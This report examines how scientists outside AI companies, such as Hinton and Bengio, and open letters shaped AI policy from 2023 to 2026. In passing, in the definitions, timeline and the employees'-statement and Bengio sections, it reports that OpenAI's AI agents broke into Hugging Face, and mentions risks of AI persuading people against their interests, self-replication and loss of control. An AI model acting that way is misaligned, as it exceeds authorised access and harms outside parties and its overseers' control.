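# Policy influence of scientists and experts outside AI companies, 2023 to 2026

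## Who counts as an outside expert and what counts as influence

Since 2023, scientists who don't work at AI companies have tried to influence government policy on advanced AI by signing open letters, testifying to legislatures, writing reports for groups of governments, taking advisory posts and helping draft laws. Some of them warn of catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Others think that worry is exaggerated and have told governments so. All of them compete for officials' attention with AI company executives, who have far more money and see their own companies' newest systems first. How well the scientists do is evidence for or against a common argument for starting or joining an AI company, which is that governments only listen to those who build the technology.

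A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. In a legislative hearing, a committee of lawmakers questions invited witnesses on the record, usually after each has submitted a written statement.

### Who is outside

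In this report, an outside expert is a researcher or specialist who, when giving advice, holds no position at a company that develops frontier models. An executive runs such a company or speaks for it. A departing insider has left an AI developer and then speaks publicly about its risks. Departing insiders have their own category because they know things that outsiders don't and no longer answer to the company where they learned them. The definition of an outside expert includes "when giving advice" because people can change categories, as several of the best-known people in this report have.

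Geoffrey Hinton is a borderline case. According to WHDH's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology’s dangers*, Hinton, whose research on neural networks shaped many of today's AI systems, worked part-time at Google for a decade. In May 2023 he announced that he had left so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", and added that Google had "acted very responsibly". Because he had been an employee as well as an academic, he strictly fits the definition of a departing insider. But he made no allegations against the company, and officials who have consulted him since presumably wanted a senior scientist's judgement more than information about Google. It seems most sensible to treat his resignation as a departing insider's act and his later advice as an outside expert's. A stricter reader could count both as a departing insider's. That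 would remove the most famous outside expert from the group, so any comparison that relies heavily on Hinton is worth redoing without him.

Daniel Kokotajlo is easier to classify. He counts as a departing insider because his time at OpenAI is a large part of why a senator would want to hear from him. He now runs a small research nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, and holds no company post. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) introduced himself to a Senate subcommittee by describing his old job at OpenAI, which was partly to forecast the future of AI. He said he had resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely.

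Helen Toner counts as both an insider and an outside expert. She sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 while working on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The board had the power to dismiss the chief executive and briefly did, and Toner speaks as a departing insider when she discusses the dismissal. She testified to a House subcommittee as an outside expert. In that testimony, which CSET published, she argued that the US government has a national security interest in protecting AI companies' trade secrets and an equal interest in monitoring what those companies are building. Her argument draws on policy research that someone with no connection to OpenAI could have done. She disclosed the board seat in her opening paragraph, so the members could discount her views if they chose.

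Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor and the world's most-cited AI researcher, is difficult to classify because in June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI systems. LawZero (2025) announced a team of more than fifteen researchers working on "Scientist AI", a system designed to answer questions truthfully and help oversee other AI, without pursuing goals of its own in the world. This report still counts Bengio as an outsider because he doesn't run a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. At its launch, LawZero presented its nonprofit structure as insulation from market and government pressures, but in September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the organisation (LawZero, 2026). That funding gives LawZero an interest in how the two governments think about AI risk, even if neither ever asks for anything. If the money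 one day pays for a model that rivals those of the leading companies, it will be hard to keep calling Bengio an outsider.

Evaluators are even harder to classify. Groups such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, employ people who hold no post at a developer but often see only what a developer agrees to show them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked every frontier developer to go much further and give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). He cited a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The comparison is weakest on independence, because bank supervisors have a legal right to their access, while evaluators get theirs from the company, which can decline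 to renew it. Amodei wants governments to require the access, which would narrow the gap. This report counts evaluators as outside experts, but their agreements with developers should be reported alongside anything they tell a government.

### The argument for a seat at the table

The argument that building AI gives people a say in policy is made more often in conversation than in print, and its wording varies. The premises are roughly that officials take large companies more seriously than they take academics or campaigners, and that companies will help shape the rules for AI whether or not anyone approves. The conclusion is that people who worry about the technology should run at least one of those companies, because otherwise the only builders involved in policy discussions will be the ones who worry least.

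Amodei's published case for Anthropic is broader than the seat-at-the-table argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company publishes its safety methods, attracts recruits because of them, and so pushes rivals to match it. Advocacy for "appropriate societal guardrails" is one of several parts of the plan, and he does not claim that governments listen to nobody else. A reader could reject the seat-at-the-table argument and still accept the rest of his case.

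AI developers are usually said to offer governments technical knowledge that academics lack. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, collected views on the industry's role in regulation. Vivek Chilukuri, who leads the technology programme at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that governments are so short of expertise that they often don't know what to ask, and that companies have distinct knowledge of what models can newly do, how well tests of them work and how training methods are changing. Nathan Leamer, who runs a group affiliated with a pro-AI political fund, called it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping its builders at a distance. Leamer's group has an obvious interest in the question, but the point about knowledge doesn't depend on him, because even a highly capable outsider can't work out how an unreleased model behaves.

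Developers can also bargain with commitments about their own conduct. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) lists the other signatories as Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor to check those controls, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. An academic could not meaningfully have signed the accord, because academics don't run companies that could carry out these promises. The academics whom the Associated Press quoted that day were commenting on the accord after its text had been settled.

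AI companies can also bargain with endorsements. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that Anthropic and OpenAI both backed an Illinois bill on outside safety audits before the legislature passed it in May 2026. Legislators can cite support from the companies a bill would regulate when opponents call it unworkable. However, Leicht's *Anthropic Against Itself* argues that a company's support only counts as an industry endorsement if its positions aren't too far ahead of the rest of the industry's. If he is right, a safety-minded developer has to moderate its positions to have this influence, and its backing carries the least weight on the positions that set it apart from its competitors.

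The last advantage is that developers can try a practice before it becomes compulsory. In *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, Anthropic proposed that the law require developers to publish a safety framework, and offered its own Responsible Scaling Policy and similar documents from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as working models. Lawmakers who copy an existing practice know that somebody can comply with it, and once it is law, a company can't quietly drop it. The drawback is that rules developers have piloted tend to require what developers already do. When a group of experts drafted recommendations for California's governor, Anthropic replied that many of them already reflected industry practices that it followed. The Associated Press made a similar observation about the White House accord.

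These advantages make a good case for governments to talk to AI companies, but a weaker one for founding such a company. Jeff Hauser, who directs the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises corporate influence on government, accepted in Chalfant's debate that officials should collect as much information as possible from companies, but he wanted the companies to be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". If a government can get the knowledge through disclosure laws, or by hiring people who can test models themselves, then no safety-minded person has to build a frontier model to supply it. The bargaining argument is harder to answer, because only Anthropic can promise to delay a model it is training. But Amodei himself conceded a drawback, writing that the Race to the Top works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

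The rival claim is that outside experts get a hearing because they are independent. An official who wants to check what a company has said needs someone with no stake in the answer. Executives who warn about their own products face suspicion that professors mostly escape, and Amodei has complained that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation draws accusations of hype and regulatory capture. Outside experts are also often invited to speak to policymakers. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported plans for a bipartisan session in September 2026 with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio addressed the UN Security Council in the same month and published the text as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*.

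The claim that one must build frontier models to be heard is therefore false if taken literally. Builders may still be heard more often, or change more once they are heard. Testing this requires carefully defining "heard" and "change".

### Four levels of influence

Access means being heard by officials, whether in a hearing, a private meeting or an advisory post. The Senate briefing and Kokotajlo's testimony are both examples.

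Uptake means that someone's finding, wording or proposal appears in an official text. Both scientists and companies achieve it. Amodei, for example, has written that Anthropic proposed an early version of the revenue exemption in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

An outcome is a decision, law or budget that changed. The money for LawZero is a change in two governments' budgets, for instance.

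Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the person not acted. People usually care about this level of influence, but nobody can observe it directly because only one of the two outcomes occurred. Evidence for it has to come from successive drafts of a text, the recollections of the people who wrote it, or similar places where the person was not involved.

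The levels can differ widely, as a hypothetical case shows. A professor testifies three times to a committee that is drafting a bill on AI accidents, and recommends that companies report serious accidents within 72 hours. The bill includes that deadline and passes. Her university counts three hearings, an adopted recommendation and a law. But the committee's staff had copied the deadline from an older cybersecurity rule before they first called her, and the chair already had the votes. They invited her because she agreed with them. The same law would have passed on the same day without her, so her counterfactual influence is zero. Meanwhile, a colleague whom no committee invited sends a staff member one email about a loophole, which leads the staff to remove it from the next draft.

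The professor's situation is probably common, since politicians like to call witnesses who support what they already mean to do. Executives' support can also make no difference, as when a company endorses a bill that already has a safe majority. Amodei's argument that a world with a carefully run Anthropic would be safer than one without it is a counterfactual claim, as hard to verify as any scientist's claim to have made a difference. Comparisons between scientists and executives tend to measure access instead of influence, because hearings and meetings are much easier to count than changes of mind.

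### Timeline, March 2023 to November 2026

- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- **1 May 2023:** Hinton announces that he has left Google, as reported in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023).
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, publishes the extinction statement, a single sentence on the risk of human extinction from AI.
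- **1–2 November 2023:** The United Kingdom hosts the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park.
- **29 September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models.
- **29 January 2025:** Bengio and an international group of experts publish the first full International AI Safety Report.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs an order against state regulation of AI, the background to Associated Press' *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (2026).
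- **6 July 2026:** Zimmermann reports that Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois has signed the bill on outside safety audits.
- **16 July 2026:** Hugging Face reports an attack, and within a week OpenAI admits that its own AI agents carried it out, according to Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026).
- **29 September 2026:** Trump and AI company leaders sign the voluntary safety accord.
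- **30 November 2026:** Amodei reveals that Anthropic has delayed training its next model, as reported by Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

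## Open letters and public statements

An open letter is the easiest way for scientists to reach a government, because they don't need an invitation. An organiser, usually a nonprofit, writes a short text, privately collects signatures from eminent people, and releases both on the same day. Reporters cover the letter because of who signed it. If it works, politicians quote it or cite it as a reason for their actions.

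Organisers also want to change what people feel able to say in public. The Center for AI Safety explained on the page hosting its extinction statement, *Statement on AI Risk*, that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share that concern, meaning that everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does. A minister who privately worries about AI may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and that fear is less reasonable once several hundred well-known people have publicly expressed the same worry. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the web forum post announcing the statement, framed the same hope in terms of the "Overton window", the range of opinions a politician can voice without seeming extreme.

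### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. By 31 March more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed. The Decoder listed Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the language-model critic Gary Marcus and three DeepMind researchers among the signatories. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies the pause would have affected most, did not sign.

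Somebody shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to launch it, and pranksters added the names of people who had never agreed to sign. Some of the real signatories then publicly qualified their support. The institute replied that it had tightened its checks and had never expected everyone to agree on every point.

UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, made the clearest official use of the letter. It called on governments that week to put its global AI ethics principles into practice, and the institute reported that UNESCO had "leveraged our letter" to do so. That counts as uptake, though all 193 member states had adopted the principles in 2021 and UNESCO already had reason to promote them. No government ordered a pause. The British government published a white paper on AI that month, and Hayward (2023) observed in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*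 that its approach was "pro-innovation" and light-touch.

The institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them, as a precedent for a pause. The comparison is slightly too favorable to the letter, because most of the people who signed it in 2023 were asking others to stop their work, while the biologists had stopped their own.

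### The extinction statement

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a much less demanding statement. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The 22-word statement proposed no policy and set no deadline. The centre said it confirmed each signature by email or in person (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). More than 350 people had signed when Roose reported the launch in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included Hinton, Bengio, and the chief executives of the three labs that had stayed off the pause letter (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic). One sitting member of the US Congress, Ted Lieu, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

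Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter almost at once and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this" (STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). Within a week, his adviser Matt Clifford warned on television that AI might help produce weapons that could "kill many humans" in two years' time (The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023)). By 7 June, on his way to meet President Biden, Sunak appeared to accept the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, but said he wanted to avoid "scaremongering" (LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023)).

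Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the sentence in full to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She attributed it to "leading AI developers, academics and experts", then proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, the body that summarises climate science for governments.

Sunak (2023) also quoted it in full, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit. He announced an AI Safety Institute and proposed an international expert panel of his own, which was the origin of the International Report. He qualified his endorsement, saying that nobody needed to lose sleep over extinction, that some experts think humans will never lose control of AI, and that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

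In these speeches, a head of government and a Commission president each quoted the whole sentence, which is the clearest form of uptake. Showing that the sentence changed a decision is harder. The Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act well before the statement was written, and the British government had announced a £100 million AI taskforce in April 2023, a month before the statement. The AI Safety Institute is a better candidate for a decision the statement influenced, because Sunak presented the institute as his answer to the warnings. This is about as direct as evidence from a speech can be, though politicians don't always give their real reasons.

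In the United States, the statement was still being cited after it had stopped prompting much action. Senator Bernie Sanders cited it in April 2026 when he opened a panel of American and Chinese researchers at the Capitol, in effect to show that his colleagues had ignored it. He complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat (Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026)). David Krueger, a Montreal AI researcher on the panel, thought governments had done little in response to three years of warnings.

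### How much the chief executives' signatures mattered

The centre's press release was headlined "Top AI Scientists Warn". News outlets focused on the executives instead, because a company chief who says his own product might kill everyone is a better story than a professor who says it. Roose's first sentence was about industry leaders warning of the technology "they were building", and DW's article was titled *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

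Politicians reasoned similarly. In September 2023, von der Leyen called it "telling that even the makers and inventors of AI" wanted political leaders to regulate (*Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*, 2023). Sunak argued in October that when so many of the biggest developers warn of a risk, leaders have a duty to act. When Sanders cited the statement in 2026, he mentioned the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as the hundreds of researchers. All three treated the warning as an admission against interest, which people tend to believe because the speaker seems to lose by making it.

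Sunak introduced the quotation as the view of "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts", although he had met the heads of the major AI companies the week before the statement came out. The executives could tell him about existential risk in private, but he would have risked looking like their spokesman if he had repeated their warnings in public. He could avoid this by quoting a statement with Hinton and Bengio at the top of the list of signatories. The credit can't be divided precisely between the scientists and the executives, because nobody released a version without the executives for comparison. The executives' signatures probably made the statement hard to dismiss as outsiders' nerves, and it was probably also hard to dismiss as marketing because the scientists had signed it.

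This supports the seat-at-the-table argument described earlier, since the developers' agreement evidently mattered. But a nonprofit with no frontier model wrote the statement and collected the signatures. Sunak also treated the developers' warning as a reason to hire people from outside their companies, which the argument doesn't predict. He said governments should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework", because the only people testing AI for safety were the companies making it.

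### The call for red lines

On 22 September 2025, during the opening week of the UN General Assembly, the Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced a third appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run it. They want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI too dangerous ever to allow, with robust enforcement. Their examples include letting an AI system decide on a nuclear launch and building systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation. They endorsed no particular line and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats, which made the call easier to sign and postponed the part governments are most likely to disagree on.

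More than 200 prominent people signed the call for global AI red lines at its launch, among them scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as ten Nobel laureates, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). The organisers now count more than 300 signatories, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. Several serving legislators also signed, including two who already supported AI regulation: Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament.

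Most of what is known about what followed the call comes from its organisers. They report contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in five countries within six months, a UNESCO working group on red lines, and a passage in the 2026 International Report that recognises red lines as an emerging idea in governance. This is considerable access and some uptake, but they list no agreement between governments of the kind the call demanded. Their account is also generous in places. It includes Pope Francis, who died five months before the launch, among the political leaders voicing support for binding guardrails.

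### The statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would have no fixed end date and would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development could happen safely and "strong public buy-in". This went further than the pause letter, which had asked for a six-month pause. Russell, who signed both, disliked the word "ban" and described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

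The institute also chose its signatories differently. Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with five Nobel laureates, but so did the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the couple. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day, and the total soon passed 50,000. None of the prominent signatories in the institute's announcement runs a frontier developer. The list was meant more to show politicians that voters of every kind agreed than to show them what experts thought.

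A poll released with the statement served the same purpose. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin 2026) reported that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that only 5 per cent supported the current state of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, inverted the second figure and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Six months later Sanders, with Tegmark on his panel, cited polling that 95 per cent of Americans opposed an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. The campaign's polling was taken up, but the figure that Sanders repeated was its weakest. The 5 per cent result doesn't show that the other 95 per cent oppose such a race, because people who reject the status quo may want almost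 anything else. The 64 per cent result is the one that concerns superintelligence.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, and other critics with policy experience objected that the statement contained no details of how a moratorium would work and that these would be very difficult to work out. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus motivates people to develop the details (both views appear in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*). The extinction statement gives his argument some support, because Sunak and von der Leyen supplied their own policies. However, they were free to choose mild ones, which they could not do under a statement that demands a prohibition.

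### Objections to the statements

Many people's first complaint about the open letters is that AI development did not stop. The pause letter is especially easy to criticise on this point because it set a deadline that passed. The institute had said beforehand in its FAQs that the necessary rules would take longer than six months, but that the letter could still help "channel the political will" for them. That defence is reasonable but almost impossible to refute, since some government is always working on AI policy. The institute also said in the FAQs that it believed the labs would like a pause but felt unable to take one because of competition. This claim is easier to test, but in 2023 it was mostly a guess about other people's motives.

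A second complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. Computer Weekly reported this criticism of Sunak's October speech. The organisers have always answered that governments can address both. The Future of Life Institute cited its support for the EU AI Act and for action against misleading claims about AI products. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told reporters that regulators could also manage the "urgent, ongoing harms". In principle they are right, but ministers have limited time and a speech can lead with only one subject. Later appeals seem to reflect some of the criticism. The red lines text lists disinformation, the manipulation of children and mass unemployment alongside engineered pandemics. Some researchers go further and reject the extinction framing altogether, as the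 later discussion of experts who doubt catastrophic risk explains.

The statements may also work as advertising. Saying that a product could end civilisation implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and investors can take note of the power while ignoring the danger. When asked whether its letter fuelled hype, the institute answered that AI systems were becoming more capable whatever one called them, that it knew of no natural barrier to further progress, and that it might be wrong. This answers the charge of exaggeration better than the charge of free publicity. The suspicion is much more plausible for Altman, Hassabis and Amodei than for the retired professors who signed, so the signatures that gave the extinction statement most of its news value also exposed it most to this objection.

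### The employees' statement of 2026

In Pacing the Frontier (2026), published on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems would soon do most of the work of designing their successors, faster than anyone could understand or control. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The number of signatories rose from 1,134 at the launch to more than 1,200 within about a day, and to roughly 1,337 by the time the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had signed, wrote about the appeal (Clark, in *Import AI 467*).

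The signatories included rank-and-file staff, Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

Some of the 2026 signatories had also signed the extinction statement in 2023. Dawn Song and Anca Dragan were Berkeley professors when they signed in 2023 and vice-presidents at Meta and Google when they signed in 2026. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who also signed both times and was by 2026 chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, said he was signing to help establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. The Center for AI Safety had used the same phrase to describe its aim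 in 2023.

The employees wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and many of the signers were in a position to know. They also wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which confirmed the Future of Life Institute's earlier guess. Because more than a thousand people from rival firms were describing their own employers, their statement was close to testimony, while professors could only infer such things from outside. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project, thought the agreement across so many "bitter rivalries" was the striking part.

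It's hard to say how much of the attention was due to the signatures, because a week earlier OpenAI had admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A letter from professors might also have drawn unusual attention that week. Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement, connected the employees' request to a proposed bill on an AI kill switch. The employees had asked the government to act because the companies couldn't. In September, a letter on a New York Assembly member's page also used the language of pacing the frontier, but it called on the labs to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves because governments were too slow (New York State Assembly, 2026).

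Insiders also face an objection that professors never do. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop," in a reply quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Other critics suspected established companies of seeking rules that would keep competitors out. In September, after Amodei and other executives had called for a slowdown more directly, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made Sinofsky's argument on Fox News, saying that a company that believes its technology is unsafe can stop without anyone forcing it to (凤凰网科技's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026)). This argument does not address the competitive pressure that the employees had described, but it is easy to make on television and could not have been made against Hinton.

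## Hinton and Bengio as public advocates

Hundreds of scientists signed the open letters, but officials have repeatedly sought out Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio individually. Both are known for their work on neural networks, the software loosely modelled on brain cells that underlies nearly all of today's AI. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe. Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Bengio is the most cited living scientist in any field, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

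These honours reward technical research, much of it decades old. They still help Hinton and Bengio get a hearing from legislators, because even those who have never read a paper on AI know what a Nobel Prize is. The two men are therefore a real but limited counterexample to the argument that only companies get heard. Neither runs a frontier developer, but officials listen to them partly because they helped invent the technology, and Hinton spent ten years at Google. Young researchers who want to influence policy can more realistically plan on a job at an AI company than on winning a Nobel Prize.

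### Hinton's resignation

Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, helped popularise backpropagation, a training method that works backwards from a network's errors to adjust its connections. He joined Google in 2013, when it bought his company for $44 million, according to Fortune (2023).

Hinton did not sign the pause letter in March 2023. He made his change of mind public on 1 May, when he explained his resignation from Google in the New York Times and said he regretted his life's work because he couldn't see how to keep "bad actors" from misusing it. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". People who found AI companies for the sake of safety rely on a more hopeful version of that argument. At the time, Hinton appealed mainly to his own profession. SiliconANGLE's *Deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google, warns of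 AI risks* (2023) reported that he wanted researchers to slow down until they understood the risks better.

Many famous people were already worried about AI in spring 2023. The Associated Press's *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) mentioned Elon Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the 99-year-old Henry Kissinger, but noted that warnings from inside AI research were attracting particular attention. Hinton had the research record to attract that attention, and his resignation gave reporters an event to write about.

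### "10 to 20 per cent"

Journalists often ask Hinton how likely a catastrophe is. In one interview, he said the chance of AI becoming much smarter than people and taking control was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", and that nearly all experts could agree on that. Fortune reported that he then narrowed the range to 10 to 20 per cent, regretted that this put him in agreement with Musk, and called the figure a "wild guess".

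In a 2024 video, Hinton said he thought the existential risk from AI was above 50 per cent, but that his figure of 10 to 20 per cent took account of the opinions of everyone he knew. Averaging in other people's views is a reasonable way to forecast, but someone who hears only the lower range will think Hinton is less worried than he is, and may treat his estimate as independent of the opinions it already includes.

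People have repeated Hinton's figure of 10 to 20 per cent but attached it to different outcomes. The Conversation quoted him as giving those odds for human extinction within three decades, which is more specific than AI taking control. It then asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) listed Hinton's range beside Musk's estimate of about 20 per cent and Amodei's of 10 to 25 per cent. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy had said 99.99 per cent, while LeCun considered any figure a wild guess and thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios cautioned that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, so the estimates aren't really comparable.

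A Nobel laureate's estimate is easy to quote but of little use to a minister, because it is hard to name a policy that makes sense at 20 per cent and not at 10. Hinton seems to recognise that the estimate is imprecise. That same month, he called the risk of losing control significant and said that experts were guessing at the odds (Wood, 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*).

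### Hinton's address to state legislators

On 28 July 2026, the day AI company employees published Pacing the Frontier, Hinton gave a keynote in Chicago at the annual summit of the National Conference of State Legislatures, an association of US state lawmakers and their staff. Pluribus News' *AI’s promise and peril loom over lawmakers’ Chicago gathering* reported that 1,000 lawmakers were attending the summit. They were a useful audience because states write much of American AI law. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (2026) cited a Stanford count of 150 state AI bills that became law in 2025 and reported that legislatures were considering more than 1,500 in 2026.

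Paul Cutler, a Republican state representative from Utah, interviewed Hinton on stage in a packed ballroom at the NCSL summit. Hendrix (2026), in *At NCSL, Geoffrey Hinton Warns State Lawmakers Not to Buy Big Tech's*, reported that Hinton admitted "nobody knows what the future's going to be like". He spoke about mass unemployment, the reliability of information and the concentration of power, and drew some applause when he defended regulation. Clay (2026), in *Bipartisanship in Action*, a lobbyist's account of the summit, adds that he warned that state tax bases would erode if machines replaced workers. Hinton compared AI to a moving car and regulation to its steering wheel, in reply to the industry's warning that regulation slows innovation. Much of the rest of the interview concerned jobs and money, which state legislatures regularly deal with.

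Eric Buckson, a Republican state senator from Delaware, recalled Hinton answering "Absolutely" when asked whether AI might stop listening to its programmers, and he found that scary. But he told Delaware Public Media that he didn't know how states could legislate against AI failing or against people relying on it too much, and he worried that over-regulation would put the US behind its competitors. Neither Hendrix nor Clay describes Hinton recommending a particular bill. Delaware's legislative session had ended four weeks earlier, so any effect on its laws would have to wait for a later session.

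Hinton's message competed with many others at the conference in Chicago. Hendrix's main impression was that lawmakers and staff were looking for ways to adopt AI faster. Google, Amazon, Meta and TikTok had elaborate displays in the exhibition hall, while campaign groups had simpler booths. The conference had just launched its own chatbot, with a cartoon dog called Nora as its mascot, and staff gave out stuffed toys of the dog during Hinton's session.

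Seven weeks later he briefed US senators at the Capitol. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) gives the date as 16 September.

### Bengio at the Security Council

Bengio had no company job to resign from, and his change of mind was less dramatic. He has traced it to the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when he concluded that human-level AI might be years away instead of decades. He signed the pause letter in March 2023. Since then he has chaired the International AI Safety Report, helped draft European rules and founded LawZero.

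In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Bengio called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. In BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), he worried about agents that could get through any company's defences, and about AI that could form bonds with people and persuade them to act against their own interests. He described the destruction of humanity as "one extreme" and said a shutdown of the banking system would also be very serious.

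A week later, on 23 September, he addressed the UN Security Council. He warned of three global threats: catastrophic misuse of AI (for example by terrorists), the concentration of power, and loss of control of AI. He asked for four main rules.

Under the first, developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which a company may go ahead unless somebody shows that its product is dangerous. The check before training matters because a model can do damage inside a company before its release. It is also harder to carry out, because the model doesn't exist yet and the experts would have to judge from earlier models, the training plan and the company's security.

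The second rule is licensing. Bengio compared frontier AI to medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, where companies need official permission to operate and can lose it.

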